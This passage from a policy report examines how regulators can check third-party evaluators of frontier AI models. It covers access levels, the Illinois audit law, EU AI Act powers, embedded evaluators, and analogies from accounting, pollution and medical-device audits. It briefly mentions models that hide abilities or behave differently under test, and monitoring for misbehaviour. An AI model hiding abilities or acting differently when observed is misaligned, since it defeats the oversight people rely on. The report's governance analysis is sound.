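A competent body can rule on a disagreement between evaluators only after somebody notices it. Officials therefore need access to the evaluators' work, which laws, contracts and developers' security rules all restrict. They also need enough skilled staff to understand what they find, and a regulator with broad legal powers may lack such staff, while one with capable staff may lack the legal right to see the work.

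### Levels of access

The table lists seven levels of access, from the least revealing to the most.

| What the regulator sees | What it can check | What it still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | That an evaluation took place, and its verdict | How the evaluator reached the verdict |
| Redacted report | The stated scope and methods | Whether the missing passages support the conclusion |
| Full report | Whether the stated reasons support the verdict, and how they compare with other evaluators' reasons | What the evaluator knew but left out |
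| Working papers | The evaluator's criterion, pass mark and internal disputes | Whether the evaluator overlooked something |
| Logs and transcripts | Whether the evaluator described the evidence correctly, and what another scoring rule would give | What the model would do under other conditions |
| Queries to the model | Whether a second team gets the same result, with the same prompts or better ones | Why the model behaves as it does |
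| Model internals (the trained parameters, and the activity inside the network as it runs) | Signs that the model hides an ability or behaves differently under test | Whether those signs are reliable, since methods for interpreting internals are immature |

Suppose Auditor A passes Larkfield, and a regulator wants to know why. The summary shows only that Larkfield passed. The redacted report shows that Larkfield ran all twelve tests, but the dates are blacked out. The full report includes the dates, and A's working papers give A's reasons for accepting a nine-day delay. The regulator can use the logs to check whether the delay lasted nine days. The regulator would have to read the transcripts or query the model to find out whether the late test was hard enough to reveal a danger.

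Officials who want to check how evaluators read a standard should ask for the evaluators' working papers before they ask for access to the model. A regulator with unlimited queries to Larkfield's model could learn exactly what it can do and still not know how evaluator A interpreted the word "before". Few AI laws give regulators a clear right to either the papers or the model. California's SB 813, for instance, requires designated evaluators only to summarise their methods once a year.

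### The audit clause in Illinois

Illinois law gives the auditor much better access than it gives the state. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, enacted as Senate Bill 315, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act.

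The developer can attach conditions to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, national security or public safety. It can require the auditor to read documents on its premises. It can also restrict note-taking and forbid the auditor to copy, keep or remove materials.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Those offices can ask for access to the report, but under the Act they too receive it "with redactions". The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information. It keeps the unredacted report for as long as the model is in use, plus five years.

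Another part of the Act exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers from public records requests if the state obtains them, so the drafters evidently expected that it sometimes would. A developer might volunteer them, or the Attorney General, who alone can sue under the Act, might obtain them in a lawsuit. But the Act does not expressly empower either office to demand them, and it does not expressly require auditors to keep working papers.

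The limits on notes could leave an inspector unable to check an auditor's judgment. Suppose Larkfield has Auditor A read its release records on a company laptop and forbids notes. A sees that the twelfth test finished nine days late, decides that this is acceptable, and reports that Larkfield "completed all twelve tests". Two years later, after an accident, the Attorney General wants to know whether A noticed the delay. Nobody can tell, because A's file contains only the report, a description of the methods and a list of the people involved. Larkfield had to keep the report, but the Act's retention rules do not mention the release records behind it.

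The Act also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In financial audit, those standards require auditors to keep working papers from which an outsider can reconstruct the work. An auditor could argue that it cannot meet them without notes, and refuse to sign. The developer could answer that the Act expressly permits the restriction. It is unclear who would win, and the question is unlikely to reach a court before the first audits in 2028.

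The auditor could satisfy both by leaving full notes in a locked archive on the developer's premises, which the developer guards but cannot open alone, and taking away a cryptographic hash of each document it relied on. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and changing a single character of the file produces a different code. The hash reveals practically nothing about a long document, so the auditor can safely take it off the premises. An inspector who later obtains the release records can recalculate the hashes and confirm that these are the records the auditor used. This would not show that the auditor understood the records, but it would stop the developer from replacing them unnoticed.

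### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act gives officials more power. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to request technical documentation from developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines.

Article 91 lets the Commission ask a developer for the records that the Act requires it to keep, and for any further information needed to assess compliance. Each request has to state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for wrong or misleading answers. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself, either to investigate a systemic risk or because the documents don't settle whether the developer complies. It can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, and it can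 demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The Commission can therefore query the model and perhaps inspect its internals.

However, both articles apply to the developer, not to the evaluator it hired. The Commission can obtain the evaluator's report from the developer, but not working papers that the developer never received. In this respect, the powers over general-purpose models are weaker than those over notified bodies, which must give their files to the national authority on request.

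National authorities do most of the enforcement for high-risk systems, and Article 74 sets out what they may see. They get full access to the documentation and to the data used to train and test the system. They may see source code only if they give reasons, need the code to assess whether the system complies, and have already exhausted the tests and checks that rely on data and documents or found them insufficient.

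An authority that suspects a face-recognition system makes more mistakes with older women would first study the test data and run the system on a balanced set of photographs. It could ask for the code only if those steps left the question open. This order makes sense for machine learning, because reading the code often reveals little about how a trained system behaves. But it takes time, and a developer that wants to delay can argue that the authority hasn't exhausted the earlier steps.

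Article 78 requires everyone who handles such information, including notified bodies, to protect trade secrets and source code. Authorities may ask only for data they strictly need, must store it securely, and must delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. These duties weaken a developer's case for refusing access. The deletion rule also makes evaluators harder to check, because comparing this year's readings with those of three years ago requires the old files. An authority that wants to make such comparisons would be wise to name them as a purpose when it first requests the data.

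The AI Office used its powers within weeks. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first formal requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. One set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. A second set asked about safety and security, monitoring after release, and independent external evaluations of models. The Commission has not said who received it, but Mondaq reports that the recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models.

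If several developers answer the questions about external evaluations by describing what they asked their evaluators to do, the AI Office can compare the scope of those evaluations, which no outsider has been able to do. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Written answers show only how a developer describes an evaluation. To see how an evaluator reasoned, the Commission would need the evaluator's papers or an interview with its staff.

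### Audit papers in China

The PCAOB's experience in China shows that a legal barrier can greatly limit even a regulator with plenty of expertise. Since 2002, American law has required firms anywhere in the world that audit companies listed in the United States to register with the PCAOB and accept its inspections. China, citing sovereignty and state secrecy, refused to admit the inspectors or let firms hand over their papers. As a result, the PCAOB could not inspect the audits of roughly 200 companies whose shares American investors could buy. An agreement in 2013 allowed it to request papers for particular enforcement cases, but this did little to help it find cases to pursue.

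In 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese café chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed that employees had invented about $300 million of sales. That December, Congress passed a law that would ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not inspect its auditor for three years running, and it later shortened the period to two. In August 2022 the Chinese authorities signed an agreement under which the PCAOB alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect. Its inspectors would see complete, unredacted audit papers, keep the information they needed, and interview the auditors. More than 30 of its staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn, and in December the board announced that it had obtained full access.

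PCAOB inspectors reviewed eight audits, four by KPMG's mainland firm and four by PwC's Hong Kong firm, and found seven of them deficient. The sample was small, and the PCAOB said that first inspections in other countries had produced similar results. But investors could not have learned of these deficiencies from the auditors' opinions, and for years no inspector could have found them either.

China stopped blocking the PCAOB after Chinese companies stood to lose access to American investors. The EU has comparable leverage over AI developers, because the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. Illinois officials are limited by their own state's law rather than by a foreign government, and the legislature could change that law in a single session. If it did, it could also copy the right to keep information, since inspectors who can look at papers but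 not retain anything would soon face the same problem as the auditors.

### Why developers limit access

Developers give three main reasons for restricting what outsiders see. They want to protect commercial secrets, such as how much computing power they use and how they train their models. They also worry about security, because every additional person and copy makes theft easier. Finally, some findings are themselves dangerous, such as a description of how a model helped with a biological weapon. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because of malicious actors and commercial sensitivity.

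METR used internal data and interviews to assess how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

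Redactions are a particular problem for anyone checking how an evaluator interprets ambiguous evidence. A reader could trust almost any competent evaluator to report clear evidence, but when it is ambiguous the verdict depends on the evaluator's judgement, and a second expert might well disagree. After reading the private version of Anthropic's risk report, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models in question was low. But it thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The two organisations had much the same material and did not fully agree on what it meant, and outsiders cannot judge between them without seeing it.

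Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

This is a respectable argument against publication, but a much weaker one against showing the evidence to officials in confidence. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report in November. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused for the company, citing commercial sensitivity and the risk of speeding up competitors. White did not explain why these concerns would apply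 to a confidential copy. Byrne (2026), replying the same day under the same title, made this point and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Anthropic might reasonably worry about leaks from a committee of politicians. A regulator with secure premises and a legal duty of confidentiality is a safer recipient, though an archive holding every frontier developer's secrets would still attract spies. That risk is a reason to let officials read the most sensitive papers where they are already kept, rather than to deny them access.

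Secrecy also slows the development of the standards themselves. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" while the science of loss-of-control risk has no settled methods, and that standards cannot develop if readers must rely on opaque judgement. Accountants settled many of their arguments by criticising one another's treatment of actual cases, which AI evaluators cannot do when only one of them has seen the evidence.

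### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company with the kind of access employees have. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match the pledge. The main results so far are a METR team at Anthropic and the agreements with four organisations that OpenAI announced on 16 November.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access for outside evaluators at Anthropic. METR is in the highest tier, which gives employee-like access. Evaluators in the middle tier do not get that access, but they see more than those in the lowest tier and can publish on terms similar to METR's. The lowest tier is for narrow investigations and includes SecureBio, which needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

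OpenAI's agreements are narrower. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with two of them.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | OpenAI approves the staff, who have six weeks |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see them | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A few models, selected internal evaluations, past transcripts and safety documents |
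| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No substantive talks with staff outside an approved list until OpenAI is involved | OpenAI decides on any further access |
| Publication | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly | OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may redact non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

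The other two organisations are METR, which is to examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire, which analyses models' internals during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the programme as a whole but says it does not meet Altman's pledge.

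Some of the evaluators' own statements support him. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI told the broadcaster NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

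According to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a colleague switched off a monitor for a weekend, Apollo cannot publish this on the engineer's word alone. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip, but it also lets OpenAI keep out a true statement that Apollo cannot establish independently. Apollo can then report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

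A regulator gains little directly from these arrangements. Transluce's full findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the public gets the redacted version. But Transluce has promised to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI granted or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. An official with powers like those in Article 91 could use that list to decide what to ask for. Requiring every evaluator to publish such a list would be worthwhile.

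The programmes are too new to judge by results. McCandlish says the work behind the assessment in METR's November reports on Anthropic began well before the pledge and was separate from it, so those reports would not count as a first result. Regulators are still paying attention. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on embedded evaluations of the most advanced general-purpose models.

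### Staff and skills

New York City's Local Law 144 shows that access is not enough. The law requires yearly bias audits of hiring software, and employers must publish a summary of each audit and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of that enforcement.

The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They also made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, and three-quarters of the calls did not reach the right place. The department had received only two complaints about such tools in two years, but that low number may reflect problems with the helpline more than employers' compliance.

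The 17 cases are potential breaches, and one company may account for several, so they do not amount to a failure rate of 17 in 32. Stricter reading by the auditors might explain part of the difference, but secrecy explains very little of it, because the law makes employers publish the summaries. The department had the legal power and could see much of the evidence, yet it found far less than the Comptroller's auditors, who in effect checked the department's work by reviewing the same companies again.

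Frontier AI would require far more of a regulator's staff. Suppose five developers each release four models a year, each model's evaluation file contains 2,000 transcripts, and an inspector needs half an hour per transcript. Reading every transcript would take 20,000 hours, or about twelve people working full time. Reading a random sample of 29 from each file would take only 290 hours, which one person could manage in two months. It would be harder to find an inspector who can tell from a transcript whether the evaluator seriously tried to draw out a dangerous ability. People with that skill mostly work for developers and evaluators.

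METR and Apollo each have six people embedded in a single company, working on a limited set of questions. A regulator that wanted the same presence at five developers would need 30 specialists, not counting any staff to check the evaluators.

The EU has tried to close part of this gap. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that a scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office and national authorities. The panel can alert the Commission to a risk, and the Commission can appoint its members to evaluate a model. But panel members are advisers, so permanent staff still have to read evaluation files month after month and remember how the last evaluator handled the same requirement.

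### Ways to see more

Secure rooms are the simplest way to address developers' fear of leaks. Officials read the documents on the developer's premises or at a government site, on machines without an internet connection, and take away only their conclusions. This protects secrets well, but officials who cannot keep notes are in the same position as Auditor A in Illinois. They need their own locked archive and the right to remove enough material to defend a finding if the evaluator challenges it.

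If a developer preserves a model, a second team can repeat an evaluation after the developer has moved to newer models. The developer would have to store the trained parameters together with the safeguards, tools and grading software that the evaluator used, since any of these can change the result. Storage is cheap compared with training, but running an old model occupies expensive computers that the developer would rather use for its current products. If the regulator runs its tests on the developer's machines, it also needs some assurance that it has received the right model. It would help if the evaluator recorded a hash of the parameters at the time of the original test.

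A regulator short of skills could take a researcher on secondment from a university or an evaluator for six months, which is much quicker than training an official. But the researcher will probably return to a small industry where many people are former or future colleagues. A secondee from METR should not review METR's files, and one from a competitor might judge them too harshly. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cool-off periods among its rules for assessors, and a regulator would need similar rules for secondees. Secondees are more useful for technical questions, such as whether a test was hard enough, than for interpreting requirements, which permanent officials have to do consistently across cases.

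State testing institutes are a more lasting source of expertise. Britain's AI Security Institute works with Anthropic on the safety and security of its models, and institutes in several other countries have taken part in the joint tests described earlier. Their staff can query models and sometimes see versions the public cannot. Developers often grant this access voluntarily, so an institute that embarrassed a company might get less of it next time.

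Such institutes mostly test models and have little practice in checking evaluators, but they could do both with the same equipment. An institute could first rerun the evaluator's prompts on a preserved model to see whether the reported result was sound, then test the model with the best prompts and tools it has. If the second result were far worse for the developer, the regulator could ask the evaluator specifically why it thought the requirement called for no more testing than it had done. The institute would need the evaluator's working papers to do this, and under current Illinois law they might not exist.

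## Consequences for evaluators, and whether checking changes their work

Suppose a competent body rules that a safety test nine days late breaks a promise to test before release. A regulator then reads Auditor A's files and finds that A has passed Larkfield and three other developers with late tests. The regulator has to decide what to do about A and about the four verdicts.

### From correction to withdrawal

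The table lists the usual responses from mild to severe. Fines come last because a regulator can combine them with any of the others.

| Response | What it would mean for Auditor A | How well it deals with a misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | A changes its manual and revises the reports that relied on the old reading | Usually enough if A accepts the ruling |
| Retraining | A's staff study the ruling and judge practice cases | Helps if staff misunderstood the manual, but not if the manual is wrong |
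| Closer surveillance | The regulator reviews more of A's files for a year or two | Shows whether A has changed its verdicts as well as its manual |
| Narrowed scope | A may still audit security, but not decisions to release a model | Stops the misreading and keeps the rest of A's work available |
| Suspension | A takes no new clients until it has fixed the problem | Gives A a strong reason to hurry, but also hurts its clients |
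| Withdrawal | A loses its accreditation or designation | Ends the misreading along with everything A does well |
| Fine | A pays a penalty | Deters deliberate leniency, but not a mistake A doesn't know it is making |

The right response depends partly on whether the audits came before or after the ruling. A's reading was defensible before the ruling, and punishing A for audits from that period would lead other auditors to protect themselves by failing any client in a doubtful case, which would harm developers that had complied. If A keeps its old reading after the ruling, it is either careless or defiant, and a heavier response is fair.

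In practice, the heaviest penalties tend to be for dishonesty. In 2024 the PCAOB fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million, then its largest fine, because staff had cheated on training exams and the firm had misled investigators. Besides dishonesty, California's grounds for suspending a designated evaluator include failing to follow appropriate standards, which might cover a serious misreading.

American law also encourages auditors to correct themselves quietly. The PCAOB keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality control out of the public report if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. This gives a firm with a faulty manual a reason to rewrite it. But other firms can't learn from the mistake, and their manuals may contain it too.

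### Verdicts already given

A misreading casts doubt on every verdict that depended on it, though usually not on all of an evaluator's work. If Auditor A misread a rule about late tests, and only four of the 30 developers it judged had late tests, the regulator needs to reopen only those four cases. It can find them quickly if A's working papers record the test dates. Otherwise, someone may have to go through all 30 developers' records again.

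Under Article 36 of the EU's AI Act, when a notified body loses some or all of its designation, the authority assesses the effect on existing certificates and orders the body to suspend or withdraw any that it issued unduly. If the body loses its designation entirely, its other certificates remain valid for nine months, provided that a national authority confirms that the AI system poses no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and another notified body takes over responsibility and finishes its own assessment within a year. It is unclear whether a certificate counts as unduly issued if it was based on a reading that was defensible at the time.

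The Indian state of Gujarat has a harsher rule on paper for the auditors who measure factories' pollution. According to *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), an auditor that files an inaccurate report can lose its certification, and the regulator can then void its reports on other plants. A plant without an audit report risks closure and the loss of its water and electricity. The rule gives plants a reason to avoid dishonest auditors, but it could also punish a plant whose own report was accurate.

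California's SB 813, as reproduced by GovBuddy, has no rule on what happens to an evaluator's past audits when its designation ends, but the state agency could set one in its procedures for ending designations.

### Why regulators hesitate

A regulator with only three qualified evaluators will be reluctant to remove one. The other two may lack the staff to take on its clients, and if developers need an audit before they can release a model, removing the evaluator penalizes them too.

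Authorities may hesitate to punish an evaluator when few others could replace it. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after its conviction over the Enron scandal, leaving four large firms to audit most of the world's biggest companies. In 2005 American prosecutors had strong evidence that KPMG, one of the four, had sold illegal tax shelters, but they agreed to defer prosecution in return for $456 million and reforms. Many observers thought the prosecutors feared reducing the four firms to three.

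Evaluators can take this reluctance into account. Suppose a lenient reading would bring an evaluator extra business worth *g*. There is a chance *p* that the regulator notices, a chance *q* that it then removes the evaluator, and a loss *L* if it does. Leniency doesn't pay as long as

g < p × q × L

If the extra business is worth $2 million and the designation is worth $20 million, a regulator that always removes offenders needs to catch just over 10 per cent of them. If evaluators expect it to remove one offender in four, it needs to catch more than 40 per cent. A regulator that will never use its harshest sanction therefore has to check much more often, or use a milder sanction that evaluators believe it will impose, such as narrowing their scope.

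This calculation applies only to evaluators who know they are being lenient. Evaluators can give wrong verdicts because they lie, because they skip work, or because they sincerely misread the standard, and a measure that fixes one of these problems may have no effect on the others.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best experiment on third-party auditors is the one Duflo and her colleagues ran in Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in their water and air, and reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Everyone involved thought the system worked badly. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the required measurements alone would often have cost more, so some auditors probably skipped them.

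The researchers worked with the Board on a trial covering 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010, they moved a randomly chosen half of the plants to a new system with four changes.

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
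- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the trial, engineers also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. About 56 per cent of the engineers' readings were within the legal limits, compared with about 85 per cent of those the auditors had reported. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Some 37 per cent of the auditors' readings were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 10 per cent of the engineers'.

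Under the new system, the gap between auditors' and engineers' findings fell from about 29 percentage points to about 5. Differences in auditor quality can't explain the drop, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at plants under the new one.

About six months after the last audits, emissions at plants under the new system were 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, a reduction that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28 per cent. The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of it. They had the most to fear from accurate reports, because the Board mostly saves its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. A few very dirty plants under the old system also influence the estimated reduction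 in emissions. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they believe those readings were genuine.

### Why the trial can't single out one reform

Every plant in the new system got the whole package, and the sample was too small to test each part separately. The parts also reinforce one another. If auditors had received the higher fee without backchecks, they could have kept it or paid some of it back to the plant. If there had been backchecks but no random assignment, an auditor could still have won clients by being known as lenient.

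The researchers have some evidence on two of the parts, the accuracy bonus and the backchecks. When the bonus began, the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations. But the bonus began for everyone in that system at once, so something else that happened at the start of 2010 might explain the jump. Auditors who had recently been backchecked at a plant under the old system also became more accurate at other plants under that system, which suggests that backchecks have an effect of their own. The researchers call this evidence tentative.

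Gujarat adopted only part of the package. In 2015 the Board began to assign auditors by software and set their fees. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that the Board had not introduced on-site backchecks by 2019. Officials gave no reason, but 3ie suggests that a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, might explain it. The reformed system may not cut false reports by 80 per cent, because it lacks the backchecks and the bonus based on them.

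The trial mainly concerned honesty and effort. The limit for one measure of water pollution was 30 milligrams per litre, and both auditors and engineers used standardised procedures, so there was little to interpret. If an auditor had sincerely misunderstood a limit, neither random assignment nor a better fee would have corrected the mistake. A backcheck could have exposed it only if the engineers understood the limit correctly.

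The results still matter for AI because evaluators don't always interpret standards sincerely. When a phrase such as "substantially complied" has two defensible readings, an auditor who wants to keep a client can choose the convenient one without lying. California's idea of having officials assign evaluators would reduce that temptation. SB 813 forbids evaluators to accept payment that depends on the result, but a developer can still pay the usual rate and hire someone else next year. Random assignment would be harder in frontier AI than in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year.

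### Auditors beyond the PCAOB's reach

Several foreign governments, including China's for many years, barred the PCAOB from inspecting audit firms on their territory. Researchers could therefore compare two groups of auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, those the PCAOB could inspect and those it could not. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* found that auditors open to inspection more often reported serious weaknesses in companies' internal controls and issued more going-concern opinions, which warn that a company may not survive. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their earnings. The two groups had shown no observable difference before inspections began.

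This comparison is useful but weaker than a randomised trial, because governments that refuse inspections may differ from others in ways that later affect audits. The measures are also indirect. In *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, Aobdia checked several common measures against the PCAOB's own findings on individual audits. Several predicted deficiencies, but audits with going-concern opinions had more deficiencies, possibly because some auditors issue these warnings to protect themselves instead of doing more work. A rise in such warnings is therefore weak evidence of better auditing.

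*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* addresses interpretation more directly. It examines audits of companies' internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent errors in the accounts. After PCAOB inspectors found more deficiencies in these audits, auditors issued more adverse opinions, which are judgments that a company's controls are ineffective. Some of the companies had misstatements in their accounts at the time, so at least some of the extra adverse opinions were deserved.

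An auditor issues an adverse opinion after finding a "material weakness", which means a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss a significant error. Adverse opinions may have risen after inspections because auditors saw how inspectors read "material" and lowered their own threshold. But audit fees also rose, which suggests that the auditors did more work and may have found more weaknesses as a result. A regulator could distinguish between these explanations by having the same auditors assess the same file before and after an inspection. If they judged it more strictly the second time, their reading would have moved closer to the inspectors' reading, which is an improvement only if the inspectors are right.

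### Notified bodies after the breast-implant scandal

For years the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical silicone. According to the European Commission's *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions* (2014), up to 400,000 women may have received PIP implants. A notified body had assessed the implants based on PIP's claim that they contained medical silicone. The fraud stayed hidden until 2010 because nobody tested the implants in a laboratory and notified bodies always announced their visits.

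EU law allowed notified bodies to visit manufacturers without warning, but they had not done so. One could call this a lack of effort, or a shared reading that surprise visits were optional. The EU's Court of Justice largely supported that reading in 2017. It held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits or examine devices, although it had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. The evaluators' shared reading was therefore mostly correct, and the fraud continued because the standard required too little of them.

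In 2013, teams of experts from the European Commission and other countries began to join national authorities in assessing notified bodies. The Commission counts 25 of these voluntary assessments in 23 countries by November 2014. In the first 22 countries, the teams found 5 to 20 failings at each body they assessed, and in about half of those countries they found major ones. The most common problems concerned proof of staff qualifications, how thoroughly the bodies reviewed manufacturers' clinical evidence, and how they sampled technical files.

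All the bodies had to correct their failings to keep their designation. In serious cases, authorities suspended bodies or narrowed their scope, and some bodies had to reassess every certificate they had issued. One lost its designation. Maxwell (2013), in *Notified bodies dropping like flies*, reported that by October 2013 authorities had sanctioned at least five of the first twelve bodies to go through a joint assessment.

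The number of notified bodies for medical devices fell from roughly 80 before the scandal to about 60 by 2017, though the count depends on which device laws one includes. The assessments explain only part of the fall. In Team-NB's *EU notified body numbers still yet to bottom out* (2015), a representative of this association of notified bodies also mentioned mergers and bodies that could not meet the new rules. Several bodies had stopped work in 2013 before anyone announced an assessment of them. The fall also isn't evidence of better work, since a merger can put two weak bodies under one name.

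The change in surprise visits is better evidence that oversight affects evaluators' work. Only five of the 22 notified bodies assessed by February 2014 had made one. Another 14 had reserved the right, mostly in their contracts with manufacturers, but had never used it. In September 2013 the Commission recommended that notified bodies visit manufacturers unannounced. By April 2014, all 42 bodies at two industry meetings said they had procedures for such visits or were finalising them, and most had begun trials or real visits. These were the bodies' own accounts, and they knew the authorities were watching. But the timing suggests that a clear written instruction changed what they thought their job required. Joint assessments alone might not have done this.

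The stricter regime also showed that a shortage of evaluators weakens a regulator. In 2023 the EU postponed the new Medical Device Regulation's deadlines for many existing devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, partly because notified bodies could not certify the devices fast enough.

### An overseer for AI auditors

The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose would do much of what the PCAOB does. It would accredit auditors and inspect their work, and for serious violations it could fine them or refer them to a body with stronger powers. As a non-profit, it could pay higher salaries than a government agency and so compete with AI companies for staff.

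Two of their suggestions would directly reveal how auditors read a standard. The overseer could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first. Funders could also pay for regular public measurements of whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. The second needs no new law, so it could begin before Congress creates an overseer. These checks would show where auditors disagree, but the overseer would still need the authority to decide who is right, or a quick way to ask someone who has that authority.

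Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be free to choose their methods, because detailed rules would soon be out of date. They acknowledge that overly flexible standards let companies shop for a favourable opinion. Several of the paper's many contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would gain work if audits became compulsory but would also have to submit to the overseer.

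### Regulatory markets

A more radical proposal would give evaluators some of the regulator's work. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) suggest that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI developer would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, which would write its own detailed requirements and check that the developer met them. The regulators would compete for clients, and the government would revoke the licence of any that failed to deliver the outcomes.

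Under this system, private regulators are meant to differ in how they turn an outcome into requirements. One might require twelve safety tests while another monitors the model continuously, and competition should reward whichever achieves the same safety at lower cost. But developers may prefer a regulator that is cheap because it demands little. If one regulator gains clients that way, the others will have to relax their requirements or lose business.

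Whether this race to the bottom starts depends largely on how the government rewards the private regulators. In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Bova, Di Stefano and Han study the problem with evolutionary game theory, in which players adopt more successful strategies over time. They warn against paying private regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour. Developers would learn to behave safely while regulators were looking hard, so regulators would catch little, earn little and invest less in better methods. Bova and colleagues instead recommend that governments reward regulators by default and withhold the reward when a regulator misses unsafe behaviour it should have detected.

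To apply this advice, the government must be able to find out what a private regulator missed, which would require repeat evaluations or file reviews by its own experts. The earlier inequality for lenient evaluators applies here too, so private regulators gain by being lenient if the government rarely checks or never revokes a licence. Outcomes are also much easier to measure for ordinary harms than for catastrophes. A government can count how often chatbots give dangerous medical advice, but ten years without an AI-assisted biological attack might be due to good regulation or to luck.

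California's proposal for licensed organisations that turn state standards into test procedures resembles a limited version of this market. But the state would write the standards and might assign the evaluations, so the organisations would have much less reason to compete by being lenient.

### Capture, cost and too few evaluators

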